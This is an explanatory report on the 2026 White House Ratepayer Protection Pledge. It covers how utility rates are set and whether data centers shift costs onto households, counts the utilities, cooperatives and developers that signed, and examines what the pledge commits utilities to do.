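# The US utilities that signed the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July 2026

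## What is the pledge, and how can a data center raise a household's electricity bill?

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House published in March 2026, is a voluntary promise that data centers' demand for power will not raise household electricity bills. A ratepayer is anyone who pays an electricity bill, and a data center is a building full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). Seven technology companies signed in March. In July the White House added electric utilities (the companies and public bodies that supply or deliver electricity), developers that build data centers and lease them out, and 23 state governors.

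Data centers used about 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study projects 9.5 to 15.3 percent for 2030, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) by Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt of the Congressional Research Service. Most data centers buy their power from the local utility, which supplies them over the same lines and from the same power plants as its other customers. Some developers plan to build their own plants instead. These developers account for a quarter of planned data center capacity, according to one industry database, but by mid-2026 only about 2 percent of the private generation they had announced was running. So whether a household pays for a data center depends largely on how its utility's prices are determined.

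### From the State of the Union to the July signing

President Donald Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. According to the transcript on govinfo (2026), he told Congress that technology companies had an "obligation to provide for their own power needs". He said they could build power plants alongside their data centers and that nobody else's prices would go up.

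On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI went to the White House to sign its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Of the pledge's five commitments, the three that affect bills most directly are to supply or buy new power, to pay for grid upgrades, and to pay for what a utility builds for them whether or not they use it. The same day, Trump declared all five commitments national policy in the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*. He said the companies "need some PR help" because people think a data center will make their electricity more expensive, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). No utility signed that day, although utilities would do much of the building and nearly all of the billing.

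On 13 July 2026, Renshaw and Kearney of Reuters reported in *White House to Rally Utilities, Data Centers for AI Power Cost Pledge* (2026) that the administration planned to bring utilities, data center developers and governors into the pledge. The governors of Montana, Wyoming and Missouri had signed by 15 July, according to Plautz, Colman and colleagues in *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (2026). On 23 July, Trump presented the enlarged list of more than 180 companies and 23 governors at the headquarters of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in Washington. He promised that household bills would "actually come down", Boak and Daly of the Associated Press reported in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* (2026). They also described the pledge as nonbinding.

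During the 2024 campaign, Trump said he would halve electricity prices within 18 months of taking office. Bloomberg Government's *Takeaways from Trump's State of the Union* (2026) contrasted that promise with the rise in prices that followed. In January 2026, electricity rates were 6.3 percent higher than a year earlier, GovCIO Media reported from federal statistics. By mid-July, the twelve-month increase had eased to 4 percent, still faster than overall inflation, according to Plautz and colleagues.

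Opposition to data centers had spread across party lines. Boak and Daly found it in rural Texas, a Republican stronghold, and New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers. A few months later, in the midterm elections of 3 November, voters made their power bills a ballot issue, as Barrett reported in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers did well in races for Congress and governor, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures against data centers, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026).

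### Who sets a utility's rates

Who sets electricity rates depends on who owns the utility. The EPA's (2026) announcement of the July signing described electric utilities as the parties "that set rates", which is only loosely true for most customers.

An investor-owned utility belongs to its shareholders and usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its territory. In exchange, it proposes its rates to a state utility commission, whose appointed or elected members decide what it may charge and how much profit it may aim for. A public power utility belongs to a city, a district, a state or the federal government. If it is local, a city council or an elected board sets its rates. An electric cooperative belongs to its customers, most of them rural, who elect a board that generally sets the rates, though some states also give their commission a say.

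Investor-owned utilities are, on average, much larger than cooperatives or municipal utilities. *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2018), a guide by the nonprofit Regulatory Assistance Project, gives figures for 2014 that still convey the proportions: 199 investor-owned utilities had about 87 million customers, while 855 cooperatives had 19 million and 824 municipal utilities had 15 million. That is an average of about 436,000 customers per investor-owned utility and 22,000 per cooperative, so a long list of cooperatives can serve fewer households than a few large investor-owned utilities.

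At the federal level, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and the wholesale markets where power companies trade with one another. It does not set household rates, but those rates generally include the transmission costs it approves. In some states, the utility owns its power plants and the state commission reviews what it spends on them. In others, independent companies own the plants, the utility buys power on a wholesale market, and the market price affects household bills.

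### How a commission arrives at a price

An investor-owned utility that wants to change its rates opens a formal proceeding before its commission, called a rate case. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (2026), University of Florida economist Kury divides this process into three steps: identifying the utility's costs, allocating them to groups of customers, and designing prices that recover them.

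The total from the first step is the revenue requirement. For a utility that owns its own plants it comes to

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed return).

The rate base is the money the utility has invested in plants, lines and substations and has not yet recovered. Depreciation is the part of that investment it recovers each year. The allowed return pays the utility's lenders and shareholders. The utility recovers fuel and wages roughly at cost, so its profit comes from investment, and it can earn more by building more. The commission is supposed to let the utility recover only costs it incurred prudently.

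In the second step, the commission divides the total among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, training material from the association of state regulators, describes this as deciding how to split a fixed sum equitably. Because the sum is fixed, if one class pays less, the others must pay more. Cost shifting occurs when customers pay costs that somebody else caused.

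Ideally, whoever causes a cost pays it, and sometimes the cause is obvious. In Kury's example, a data center 50 yards from a substation should clearly pay for the 50 yards of line. But if the substation itself needs enlarging, or the utility needs another power plant, the cost will probably be shared because these become part of a grid that everyone uses. Analysts may divide shared costs among customer classes by how much electricity each class uses over the year, how many customers it has, or how much power it demands when the whole system is busiest. Under the last method, a data center that can predict the peak and cut back briefly may escape costs that a family cooking dinner cannot. Cryptocurrency miners in Texas have already done this.

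Households also aren't always well represented in debates over how to divide costs among customers. Factories, retailers and data center companies hire experts to propose allocations that suit them. Nearly every state has an official consumer advocate, but according to Kury, that office often has to represent all customers impartially, so it cannot argue for moving costs from one class of customer to another.

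### A billion dollars for one data center

A hypothetical utility serves 500,000 households, which use half of its electricity. Shops, offices and factories use the other half. The utility's existing power plants and high-voltage lines cost $200 million a year, and the commission splits that cost among customers in proportion to the electricity they use. Households therefore pay $100 million a year in total, or $200 each. The rest of their bill, which covers things like fuel and local wires, stays the same in this example.

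Now a company asks the utility to supply a data center that will use a fifth of all the electricity the utility sells. The utility spends 1 billion dollars on a new plant and lines. With an allowed return of 7 percent, that adds 70 million dollars to the revenue requirement in the first year, and depreciation adds another 30 million. The utility must now recover 300 million dollars a year instead of 200 million.

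| What happens | Data center pays per year | Each household pays per year | Change for the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data center covers the whole new cost | $100 million | $200 | none |
| The commission averages old and new costs over all customers | $60 million | $240 | +$40 |
| The data center never opens and owes nothing | $0 | $300 | +$100 |
| The data center covers the new cost and $20 million of the old | $120 million | $180 | −$20 |

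If the data center covers everything it caused, households notice nothing. This is the outcome that the pledge describes.

Under averaging, the data center pays a fifth of the system's $300 million annual cost, or $60 million, because it uses a fifth of the electricity. But the utility spent $100 million a year to serve it. Other customers pay the remaining $40 million, and households pay half of that, at $40 each. This happens because the new plant costs more per unit of electricity than the old ones and averaging spreads the difference, not because anyone broke a rule or hid a charge. If the new plant had been cheaper per unit, averaging would have lowered everyone's bill, which is one reason sweeping claims in either direction about data centers and bills tend to be wrong.

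Households fare worst when a utility builds a plant for a data center that never opens, because the utility still recovers the plant's cost and only its existing customers are left to pay. This is plausible, since Lawson and colleagues cite a bank's estimate that only 50 to 60 percent of the data center capacity scheduled for the next year or two will come online on time. A contract can protect households by requiring the data center to pay a minimum charge even if it uses less power than it reserved. Utilities write such terms into large-load tariffs, which are published prices and conditions for very big customers. The commission could also rule that the spending was imprudent and make shareholders absorb the loss, or the utility might find another buyer for the power.

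If the commission allows the full cost, though, the utility's lenders and shareholders collect the same 70 million dollars in all four rows of the table, so the choice among them matters much less to the company than to its customers. A cooperative has no outside shareholders to absorb a loss, so its members bear most of the cost of a bad decision. Kury notes that cooperative boards and city councils may have no full-time experts to help them evaluate such decisions.

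The costs described above pass through a rate case. A data center can also raise bills through the wholesale power market, where its demand can increase the price for every buyer. Households may then pay more even if their utility built nothing to serve the data center.

### How a large customer can lower bills

The last row of the table shows how a data center can lower household bills, and utilities and data center companies rely on this case when they argue that growth is good for households. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, because the lines and plants cost the same whether they are busy or idle. A new customer who pays a little more than the cost of serving it therefore leaves less for other customers to cover. In the example, a contribution of 20 million dollars to the existing costs saves each household 20 dollars a year.

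There is some evidence that this has happened. Lawson and colleagues summarize a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory analysis of retail prices from 2019 through 2025, which found that electricity prices generally fell in the states where data center demand grew most, although they rose or held steady in some of them. The main cause of price increases across the country was utilities' own investment in the grid, mostly to replace aging equipment and harden it against damage. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), Beer, Chan and colleagues at the consultancy E3 found that Amazon data centers in four utility territories paid an average of 3.4 million dollars more per site than it cost to serve them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded that work and reviewed it before publication. Even so, Beer and colleagues call the risk of cost shifting real,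 and they note that many studies in the field show correlation, not cause. Past results are a weak guide where spare capacity has run out, because the next data center there needs new power plants built at today's prices.

Lower costs per customer do not reach households automatically either. Rates typically change only every few years, when a commission reviews a utility's costs and sales. Burgess, a consultant at Current Energy Group, argues in an opinion article, *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (2026), that some utilities are asking for new rates based on current costs but older, lower sales figures. If the invented utility did the same, and its commission set rates as though the data center had not yet arrived, the company would keep the extra 20 million dollars until the next rate case.

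## Which utilities signed, and were there really 200?

About 160 utilities, cooperatives and trade associations, not 200, had signed the pledge when Trump presented the enlarged list on 23 July 2026. The figure of 200 also includes data center developers and state governors. By 23 November, the list had grown to 279 entries from the electricity industry, or about 255 utilities after excluding trade associations and subsidiaries listed alongside their parent companies.

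The White House labels electric cooperatives separately from utilities, although cooperatives are utilities too. An entry labelled "Utility" is therefore usually an investor-owned or public power utility. A report that "55 utilities" signed leaves out about two thirds of the power suppliers that signed.

### How 160 became 200

NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* has the most complete breakdown from July: 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives, 28 data center developers and 23 governors. Of these 212 new signatories, 161 came from the electricity industry. The total excludes the seven technology companies that signed in March.

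The Associated Press published nearly the same numbers. Its report, which ABC News ran as *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026), gave at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 developers. The other 105 are almost certainly cooperatives, though the report doesn't specify their type, since NOTUS counted 106. If the 187 had included the seven technology companies, only 98 would be left for cooperatives, which fits less well. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, combined utilities and cooperatives into "more than 150 electricity sellers" and counted 29 developers. The three reports' developer counts differ by only one or two, perhaps because companies were still signing that day.

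The White House described the total of 212 correctly. Its announcement, *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*, referred to more than 200 additional "utilities, data center developers, cooperatives, and states". Shortly before the event, Guillén (2026) reported almost 200 more signers in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, also without suggesting that they were all utilities. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* put the total at nearly 200 utilities, data center companies and governors.

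Others shortened the description and changed its meaning. Moon (2026), in *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*, called all the signatories companies. By the NOTUS figures there were 189 new companies, or 196 with the seven from March, so the total passes 200 only if the governors are included. Tri-County Electric Cooperative, in the Oklahoma Panhandle, announced that it was among the first 188 utilities in the country to sign. Pierce repeated this in the *Leader & Times*, a newspaper in nearby Liberal, Kansas. The 55 utilities, 106 cooperatives and 27 developers add up to 188. If that is where the number came from, the cooperative counted data center developers such as Equinix and Digital Realty as utilities.

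The EPA also said the expansion included state legislators. None of the published counts includes a figure for them, and the White House names only governors, technology companies, power suppliers and data center developers as participants.

### From 189 companies to 327 entries

The White House web page *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists the names. The page is undated, but a copy from 23 November 2026 has 327 entries below the governors, of which 72 are labelled Utility, 207 Cooperative and 48 Data Center. The 48 are the seven technology companies from March and 41 other data center companies.

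The table compares this with the July counts. It leaves out the seven technology companies throughout.

| Count | Utilities | Cooperatives | Other data center companies | Governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, 23 July | 55 | 105, by subtraction | 27 | 23 |
| NOTUS, July | 55 | 106 | 28 | 23 |
| MeriTalk, July | More than 150, cooperatives included | In the previous column | 29 | 23 |
| White House list, 23 November | 72 | 207 | 41 | Listed separately |

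The list grew by 131 entries in the four months after the NOTUS figures, and 101 of those were cooperatives. The number of cooperatives nearly doubled, while entries labelled Utility rose by about a third. Most of the large investor-owned companies had already joined by July, leaving fewer to recruit.

The White House does not give signing dates, so it is hard to tell who joined late, but a few groups of signatories published their own lists at the time. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities, states and other public bodies, named 17 public power signatories in its 24 July newsletter. Sixteen of them are on the November list, and 14 of those are labelled Utility. The association itself also has that label, but no other public power body does.

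This helps explain the later growth. If the White House used the same labels in July as in November, public power accounted for at least 15 of the 55 utilities in July and exactly 15 of the 72 in November, so the additional 17 would all be investor-owned companies or their subsidiaries. Three Nebraska public power districts (Butler, McCook and Norris) are on the November list but not the association's, though the White House labels them Cooperative. They probably joined later, unless the association overlooked them.

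Pierce named nine local cooperatives in Oklahoma that had signed by about the beginning of August. All nine are on the November list, which also includes a tenth Oklahoma cooperative, Cotton Electric. Pierce did not name Cotton, so it probably signed after that.

Statements by the signatories support much of the rest. The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of quotations from the day of the event, includes confirmations from American Electric Power, the Tennessee Valley Authority, Indiana Michigan Power and OGE Energy. *Alabama Power signs on to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Yaffee, 2026) reports the signature of Alabama Power, which shares a single entry with two other companies. The list misspells CenterPoint Energy of Houston as "CenterPointe" and Holston Electric Cooperative of Tennessee as "Holtson", so somebody seems to have typed it by hand.

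### Who the signatories are

The White House's three labels group very different organizations together. A company that delivers power to millions of people in Chicago and Philadelphia has the same label as the association of public power utilities, which delivers none. Below is a rough breakdown of the 327 entries by what each organization does.

| Kind of signatory | Entries | Examples | Where they are |
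|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities and their parent companies | 57 | Duke Energy, Southern Company, NextEra Energy, Exelon, PG&E | Most of the country, with large gaps in New York and New England |
| Public power utilities and agencies | 16 | Tennessee Valley Authority, Salt River Project, Santee Cooper, Omaha Public Power District | The Southeast, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Texas and the West |
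| Cooperatives that supply or serve other cooperatives | 22 | Basin Electric, Tri-State, Oglethorpe Power, East Kentucky Power | The Great Plains, the Midwest, the South and the Mountain West |
| Local cooperatives | 174 | Rappahannock Electric, Jackson EMC, CoServ, Cordova Electric | Mostly the South, the Midwest and the Plains |
| Trade associations | 10 | American Public Power Association, National Rural Electric Cooperative Association | National, regional and state |
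| Data center and technology companies | 48 | Amazon, Google, Equinix, QTS | Nationwide |

The investor-owned companies serve most of the people the pledge could affect. Duke serves much of the Carolinas, and American Electric Power has utilities from Texas to Virginia. Dominion Energy supplies most of northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Exelon's utilities deliver power in and around Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. The pledge covers California's three large investor-owned utilities through PG&E, Southern California Edison and Sempra, which owns San Diego Gas & Electric. Hawaiian Electric also signed.

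The governors who signed the pledge are all Republicans, but the utilities that signed also serve customers well outside those governors' states. A household in San Diego or Chicago, for example, may be served by a utility that signed even though the state's governor did not.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that serves 10 million people in seven states, is the largest public power signatory. It sells most of its power to local utilities, which resell it to households. The Salt River Project, which serves the Phoenix area, and Santee Cooper, which the state of South Carolina owns, also signed. So did the Nebraska and Omaha public power districts in Nebraska, where public bodies and cooperatives supply all electricity customers. Northern Wasco County People's Utility District in Oregon is a far smaller signatory, but its territory includes The Dalles, where Google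 has run a data center since 2006.

Cooperatives come in two tiers. A local cooperative owns the poles and wires that reach its members' homes. Many local cooperatives jointly own a larger one that generates or buys power for all of them. Basin Electric in North Dakota and Tri-State in Colorado are examples of the larger kind. In Georgia, three companies that all signed the pledge divide the work: Oglethorpe Power owns power plants, Georgia Transmission owns high-voltage lines, and Georgia System Operations runs the control center.

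A large wholesale cooperative counts as a single entry, but its decision can affect households served by all the local cooperatives it supplies. If it builds a power plant for a data center and recovers the cost from all those cooperatives, households pay through their local cooperative whether or not it signed. But a local cooperative that signs and buys all its power from a nonsignatory controls only part of what its members pay.

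Local cooperatives make up more than half of the list. Some are large suburban companies. Jackson, Cobb and Sawnee serve parts of the Atlanta suburbs, CoServ serves growing towns north of Dallas, and Rappahannock Electric's territory in Virginia has become attractive to data center developers. Cordova Electric Cooperative, by contrast, serves an Alaskan fishing town that no highway reaches, but it counts as one signatory, just as Duke Energy does.

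The cooperatives are also unevenly spread. About 20 of the entries labelled Cooperative are from Mississippi and nearly as many are from Georgia, but only one, Eastern Maine Electric Cooperative, is from New England. According to Pierce, there are 830 local cooperatives nationwide, so about a fifth had signed by November. In Oklahoma, 30 percent had already signed by the summer.

### What inflates the count

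American Electric Power has eight entries on the list: the parent company, AEP Ohio, AEP Texas, Appalachian Power, Indiana Michigan Power, Kentucky Power, Public Service Company of Oklahoma and Southwestern Electric Power Company. The company told the White House that its "operating companies have signed", so the subsidiaries' signatures are real. They are legally separate utilities that answer to different state commissions. But counting the entries as eight independent decisions would overstate how widely the idea has spread.

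Three other groups have the same problem on a smaller scale:

- ALLETE appears with Minnesota Power, which is a division of ALLETE, and with its subsidiary Superior Water, Light & Power.
- UNS Energy, in Arizona, appears with its subsidiaries Tucson Electric Power and UniSource Energy Services.
- Southern Company has one entry, and its subsidiaries Georgia Power, Alabama Power and Mississippi Power share another.

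Counting each of these four groups once reduces the 57 investor-owned entries to 45. Not all 45 are independent of each other, since Sempra owns most of Oncor, which delivers power in Dallas and much of the rest of Texas.

However, the White House did not apply one rule to every company. Duke Energy, Exelon and Berkshire Hathaway Energy (whose utilities include PacifiCorp in the West and MidAmerican in Iowa) each own several utilities but have only one entry. If they had listed their subsidiaries as American Electric Power did, the total would be even higher. The number of entries depends partly on how each company filled in the form, so it can overstate or understate support.

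Ten trade associations also inflate the count, because none of them runs a power system for households. The White House labels the American Public Power Association and the Large Public Power Council as utilities, and the other eight as cooperatives. Six of those eight are the national association of rural cooperatives and state associations from Louisiana, Minnesota, Mississippi, North Dakota and Oklahoma. The other two, the Public Power Council in the Northwest and the Tennessee Valley Public Power Association, represent utilities that buy federal power.

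An association's signature is hard to interpret. Scott Corwin, who heads the American Public Power Association, said it had signed "on behalf of public power". The association then listed only 17 individual signatories, including other associations, so its signature did not mean that every city-owned utility in the country had joined. Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota Cooperatives Sign Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports only the association signing, despite its headline. Some Minnesota cooperatives, such as Lake Country Power and Crow Wing Power, are on the November list in their own names. Others are not, and the association does not set their rates.

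Removing the ten associations and the twelve surplus corporate entries from the 279 power industry entries leaves 257. One or two of these may be duplicates. "Central Electric Cooperative" and "Central Electric Cooperative, Inc." have the same web address, as do the Tri-County cooperatives in Texas and Oklahoma. But several cooperatives around the country are named Central or Tri-County, so the mistake could be in the addresses. Four cooperatives in North Dakota share a web address but are separate organizations, and the two entries for "Southeastern Electric Cooperative" have different addresses because one is in South Dakota and the other in Oklahoma. About 255 is therefore a reasonable estimate.

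The July count of 161 needs the same corrections, but making them exactly would require a copy of the list from that day. Indiana Michigan Power signed alongside its parent on 23 July, and at least four associations had signed by then, so the number of separate utilities must have been below 161.

### Who is missing

The list has few utilities from the Northeast. Consolidated Edison, the utility for New York City, was not on it in November, and neither was Eversource, which serves much of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire. National Grid appears only as National Grid Ventures, its arm for projects outside its regulated utilities. It is unclear from the entry whether the National Grid businesses that deliver electricity to households in upstate New York and Massachusetts are included. Avangrid, which owns utilities in New York, Connecticut and Maine, did sign.

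These gaps may matter less than their size suggests, because data center growth has been concentrated elsewhere. The absence of Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative matters more, because it supplies part of the data center cluster around Washington and its members are therefore more exposed than most households to the costs the pledge addresses. Its larger neighbor Dominion signed, as did Rappahannock Electric, so households a few miles apart can differ in whether their utility made the pledge.

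Several of the largest wholesale cooperatives are also missing, including Associated Electric in Missouri, Great River Energy in Minnesota and Old Dominion Electric Cooperative in Virginia. The city-owned utilities of Los Angeles, San Antonio, Austin, Seattle and Sacramento are missing too. The list doesn't include reasons. A utility may be missing because it refused to sign, but it may also not have been asked, may have seen no need, or may have preferred to rely on rules it already had.

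The status of two organizations is unclear. Dairyland Power, a wholesale cooperative in Wisconsin, sent its chief executive, Brent Ridge, to the July event. It then announced that the pledge matched its own position and directed readers to the list of signatories, but it never said that it had signed. In November, the list still did not include Dairyland, though it did include several of the local cooperatives Dairyland supplies, such as Riverland Energy and Dunn Energy. The American Public Power Association named ElectriCities of North Carolina, which represents city-owned utilities, as a signatory in July, but the White House list does not include it. The discrepancy could be due to a clerical error or a change of mind.

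The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, isn't on the White House list, although its counterparts for public power and cooperatives are. In *America's Electric Companies Are Protecting Customers* (2026), the institute welcomed the expansion and recalled that it had supported the pledge in March, but it did not claim to have signed. Its absence makes little practical difference because most of its large members signed for themselves.

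A more important gap is the companies that own power plants but no local wires. Constellation and Vistra are two of the largest, and neither signed. They sell electricity at market prices, so state commissions do not set their profits as they do for regulated utilities. Exelon signed, but it spun off its power plants as Constellation in 2022, so its promise covers the wires in Chicago and Philadelphia but not the plants that supply them. Some owners of independent plants, such as NextEra and AES, are on the list because they also own regulated utilities.

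No state utility commission has signed the pledge, although the White House says on its page that regulators, buyers and sellers of electricity have all now made commitments. It was answering skeptics who doubted that technology companies could keep household prices down when all three groups help determine them. The White House counts governors as the regulators, but in most states a governor at most appoints the commissioners. The pledge also leaves out a large part of the wholesale market because Constellation and Vistra have not signed.

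### Does the pledge cover 80 percent of the country's power?

On the day of the July event, the White House said that the pledge covered 80 percent of all power delivered to American homes and businesses and protected 263 million people "when a data center is built nearby". The EPA put the 80 percent figure in the subtitle of its own announcement. Neither explained how it was calculated. The page listing the signatories repeats both numbers without giving a method and adds that 263 million is three quarters of the country.

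The population figure of 263 million is at least plausible. The Edison Electric Institute says its members serve nearly 250 million Americans. Con Edison, Eversource and some smaller members did not sign, and excluding them might lower the total to 230 million. Adding TVA raises it to 240 million. Cooperatives and other public power bodies would have to serve the other 23 million. Pierce reported, using the national association's figures, that cooperatives serve 42 million people in total, and several large wholesale cooperatives signed, so they could account for the difference.

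This estimate is rough, and it tests only the number of people. Testing the 80 percent figure would require each signatory's electricity sales. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, collects those figures every year, along with the number of customers. The White House could have shown how it reached the 80 percent figure by publishing a table of signatories and their sales.

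The result also depends on how one treats overlapping signatures. For example, Clay-Union Electric in South Dakota buys its power from East River Electric, a regional cooperative, which gets most of its own from Basin Electric. All three signed, so adding up their sales would count some of the same electricity three times. The same problem arises with TVA and the Tennessee cooperatives that buy from it. A careful calculation would count each household and each unit of electricity once, at the point of delivery.

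If the signatures of the two national associations counted for every cooperative and public power utility, the pledge would cover well over 90 percent of the population, leaving out only customers of investor-owned utilities that hadn't signed. The White House gave a lower number, so it probably did not count them this way. That is the more cautious choice, since an association cannot commit its members to particular rates.

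It is also unclear what it means to cover "delivered" power. In most of Texas, and for many customers in states such as Ohio and Pennsylvania, one company delivers electricity and another sells it. Because Oncor signed, the 80 percent may include all the power that flows through its wires, even though Oncor does not control the price a Dallas household pays its retailer for electricity. Vistra, which did not sign, may own that retailer.

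Both figures stayed the same while the list grew by 131 entries. New cooperatives would not have changed them much. A hundred local cooperatives of average size serve about 5 million people, or 1.5 percent of the population, and some of those people may already have been counted because their wholesale supplier had signed. Some of the new investor-owned entries are presumably larger, unless they are mostly subsidiaries of companies that had joined by July. An exact recount would almost certainly have changed the 263 million figure, so the White House seems to have kept its July estimate.

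## What did a utility promise by signing?

Each utility most likely promised to do as much as its position allows to make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. This assumes that utilities signed the same text as the governors, which is not certain because the White House has not published a copy with utilities' signatures. The White House wrote the pledge's five commitments for companies that build data centers and did not change their substance when utilities joined.

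### Five commitments for companies that build data centers

The White House text of March 2026 begins with a call from Trump to AI companies and hyperscalers, which are technology companies that run very large data centers for their own services. He asks them to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, "no matter what". The companies agree to protect consumers from price increases due to data centers, and to lower electricity costs in the long term. They promise to do this in five ways:

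1. They will build, bring or buy the new power supply they need and pay its full cost. The power must come from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and where possible the companies will add extra capacity for the public.
2. They will pay for all the new delivery equipment their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs", which are the costs of reinforcing parts of the grid that other customers share.
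3. They will negotiate separate rates with their utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.
4. They will hire locally and set up training programs in the places where they build.
5. They will coordinate with grid operators and, whenever possible, make their backup generators available when power is scarce.

A utility can't literally keep most of these commitments. It has no data centers of its own to supply or connect. If it paid the full cost of a new power plant, it would normally recover the money through its rates, so households could end up paying. The commitments mention utilities only once, as the party that companies negotiate rates with, so a utility that made the same promise would be agreeing to negotiate with itself. Local hiring, which has little to do with electricity bills, is the one commitment it could keep more or less as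 written.

A utility recovers nearly all its spending from customers, so the effect on households depends on which customers pay. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, overlooked this when it wrote that everyone involved in building and powering data centers would have to cover "their OWN costs" instead of passing them on to families. The White House included the comment in its collection of reactions to the July event.

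### The July addendum

In July the White House added one sentence to the end of the pledge, in which signers promise to implement its principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". The stated aims are to protect consumers from price increases due to data centers and to lower long-term electricity costs, while developing the infrastructure the country needs. The names of 23 governors appear below the sentence, but no utility or cooperative is listed there.

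According to the Montana Governor's Office's *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (8 July 2026), Governor Greg Gianforte agreed "to implement the framework", while the companies had the duty to pay.

It is unclear whether utilities signed the same sentence. Neither a copy signed by a utility nor a separate text for utilities seems to be public. The phrase "in our respective positions" suggests that utilities signed the same sentence, since it suits a mixed group of signers better than a group of governors. The EPA also described the expansion as extending the same obligations to utilities, developers and states. But Tri-County Electric Cooperative in Oklahoma wrote, in a press release that Pierce quoted, that participating utilities and companies "pledge to support policies and practices" that protect ratepayers from price increases. That wording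 appears nowhere in the White House text. The cooperative may have been paraphrasing, or quoting a form that only utilities received.

The White House web page that lists the signatories describes the five promises as "commitments companies make when they sign", and in two of them the White House replaced "companies" with "signatories". Taken literally, that would commit every small cooperative on the list to investing in the communities where it builds data centers. The addendum is a more plausible account of what utilities agreed to, because they could carry it out.

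The addendum's signers also made a much weaker promise than the technology companies did. They promised only to make an effort, with lower costs as the goal. In the March proclamation, the White House said the technology companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. The EPA repeated this in July, saying that "signatories guarantee" it, though by then most signatories were utilities and cooperatives.

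How much effort the pledge requires depends on what the signer controls. If a state commission rejects the separate data center rate that an investor-owned utility proposes, the utility has arguably kept its word. Most cooperative boards and the Tennessee Valley Authority set their own rates, so they would have less of an excuse for not adopting one. ITC Holdings, another signatory, owns high-voltage lines and has no household customers whose rates it could protect. A trade association can only encourage its members.

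### What each commitment could mean for a utility

The White House has not explained how utilities should carry out principles that were not written for them. The table below is therefore an interpretation, based on what utilities can do.

| Data center company's commitment | What a utility could do |
|---|---|
| New power supply | Charge the data center for a new plant through a separate rate, or connect a plant that the company brings |
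| Delivery upgrades | Require payment before construction starts, including a contribution to shared parts of the grid |
| Payment whether or not it uses the power | Propose a rate with a minimum charge, a long contract and an exit fee, and ask for collateral |
| Local jobs | Train local line workers and technicians |
| Backup generation | Write into the contract a right to call on the data center's generators during shortages |

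A utility that only delivers electricity will find it difficult to add power supply. PPL Corporation (2026), whose Pennsylvania utility owns no power plants, pointed to a joint venture with the investor Blackstone Infrastructure. The venture is meant to build plants for data centers in PJM, the grid and power market that covers Washington, DC, and 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. PPL hopes the extra supply will ease wholesale prices over time. The venture would also be a new source of profit for PPL, so it is hard to count it as a concession to ratepayers.

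It is hard to decide which delivery upgrades a data center "requires". PPL's new rate in Pennsylvania requires up-front payment for "directly assignable upgrades", which usually means equipment that serves one customer. The pledge also covers upgrades to the shared network, so the up-front payment alone would not satisfy it, though PPL's minimum bills may recover some of those shared costs later. An article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, described this commitment as fair but "not straightforward" to execute.

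The easiest promise for utilities to write into a contract is the one to pay for power whether or not a data center uses it. The law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit Ratepayer Protection* calls this "take-or-pay", the industry's term for a minimum charge. But the pledge does not specify how high the charge should be or how long it should last.

The invented utility from earlier spends $1 billion on a plant and lines for one data center and must recover $100 million in the first year. If the data center never opens but still owes a minimum charge of 80 percent of that $100 million, other customers must cover the remaining $20 million. Households pay half of that, or $20 each. Only a minimum charge of 100 percent would protect them completely.

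Suppose instead that the data center opens, pays in full for 15 years and then leaves. The utility recovers 30 million dollars of its investment each year through depreciation, so it has recovered 450 million by then. The other 550 million is still in its rate base, and its remaining customers will probably have to pay for it unless the utility finds another buyer for the power. The utility could prevent this with a longer contract, faster depreciation or a large exit fee. A 15-year contract with no exit fee would arguably meet the wording of the pledge, because the data center paid for its power whether or not it used it.

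Who can call on backup generators depends on the region. In PJM, the grid operator is separate from the local utilities, which would mainly help coordinate. In most of the Southeast, utilities such as Southern Company operate the grid themselves, so the commitment could let them call on the generators directly. Most backup generators burn diesel, and air permits usually limit how long they may run, so "whenever possible" may not be often.

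### What the text leaves out

Much of what a utility would need in order to turn the pledge into a rate is missing:

- There is no size threshold. In its July announcement the White House referred to "large data center operators", but the pledge itself contains no number of megawatts, so each utility must decide whether a small facility counts.
- There is no deadline. A utility could propose a separate rate next month or in five years.
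- Nobody has to report anything, whether to the White House, to a state commission or to the public.
- There is no definition of full cost. It might cover only the new plant and lines, or it might also include a share of the existing grid and the effect of a data center's demand on wholesale prices.
- There is no penalty, and nobody has the job of deciding whether a signatory has broken its word.

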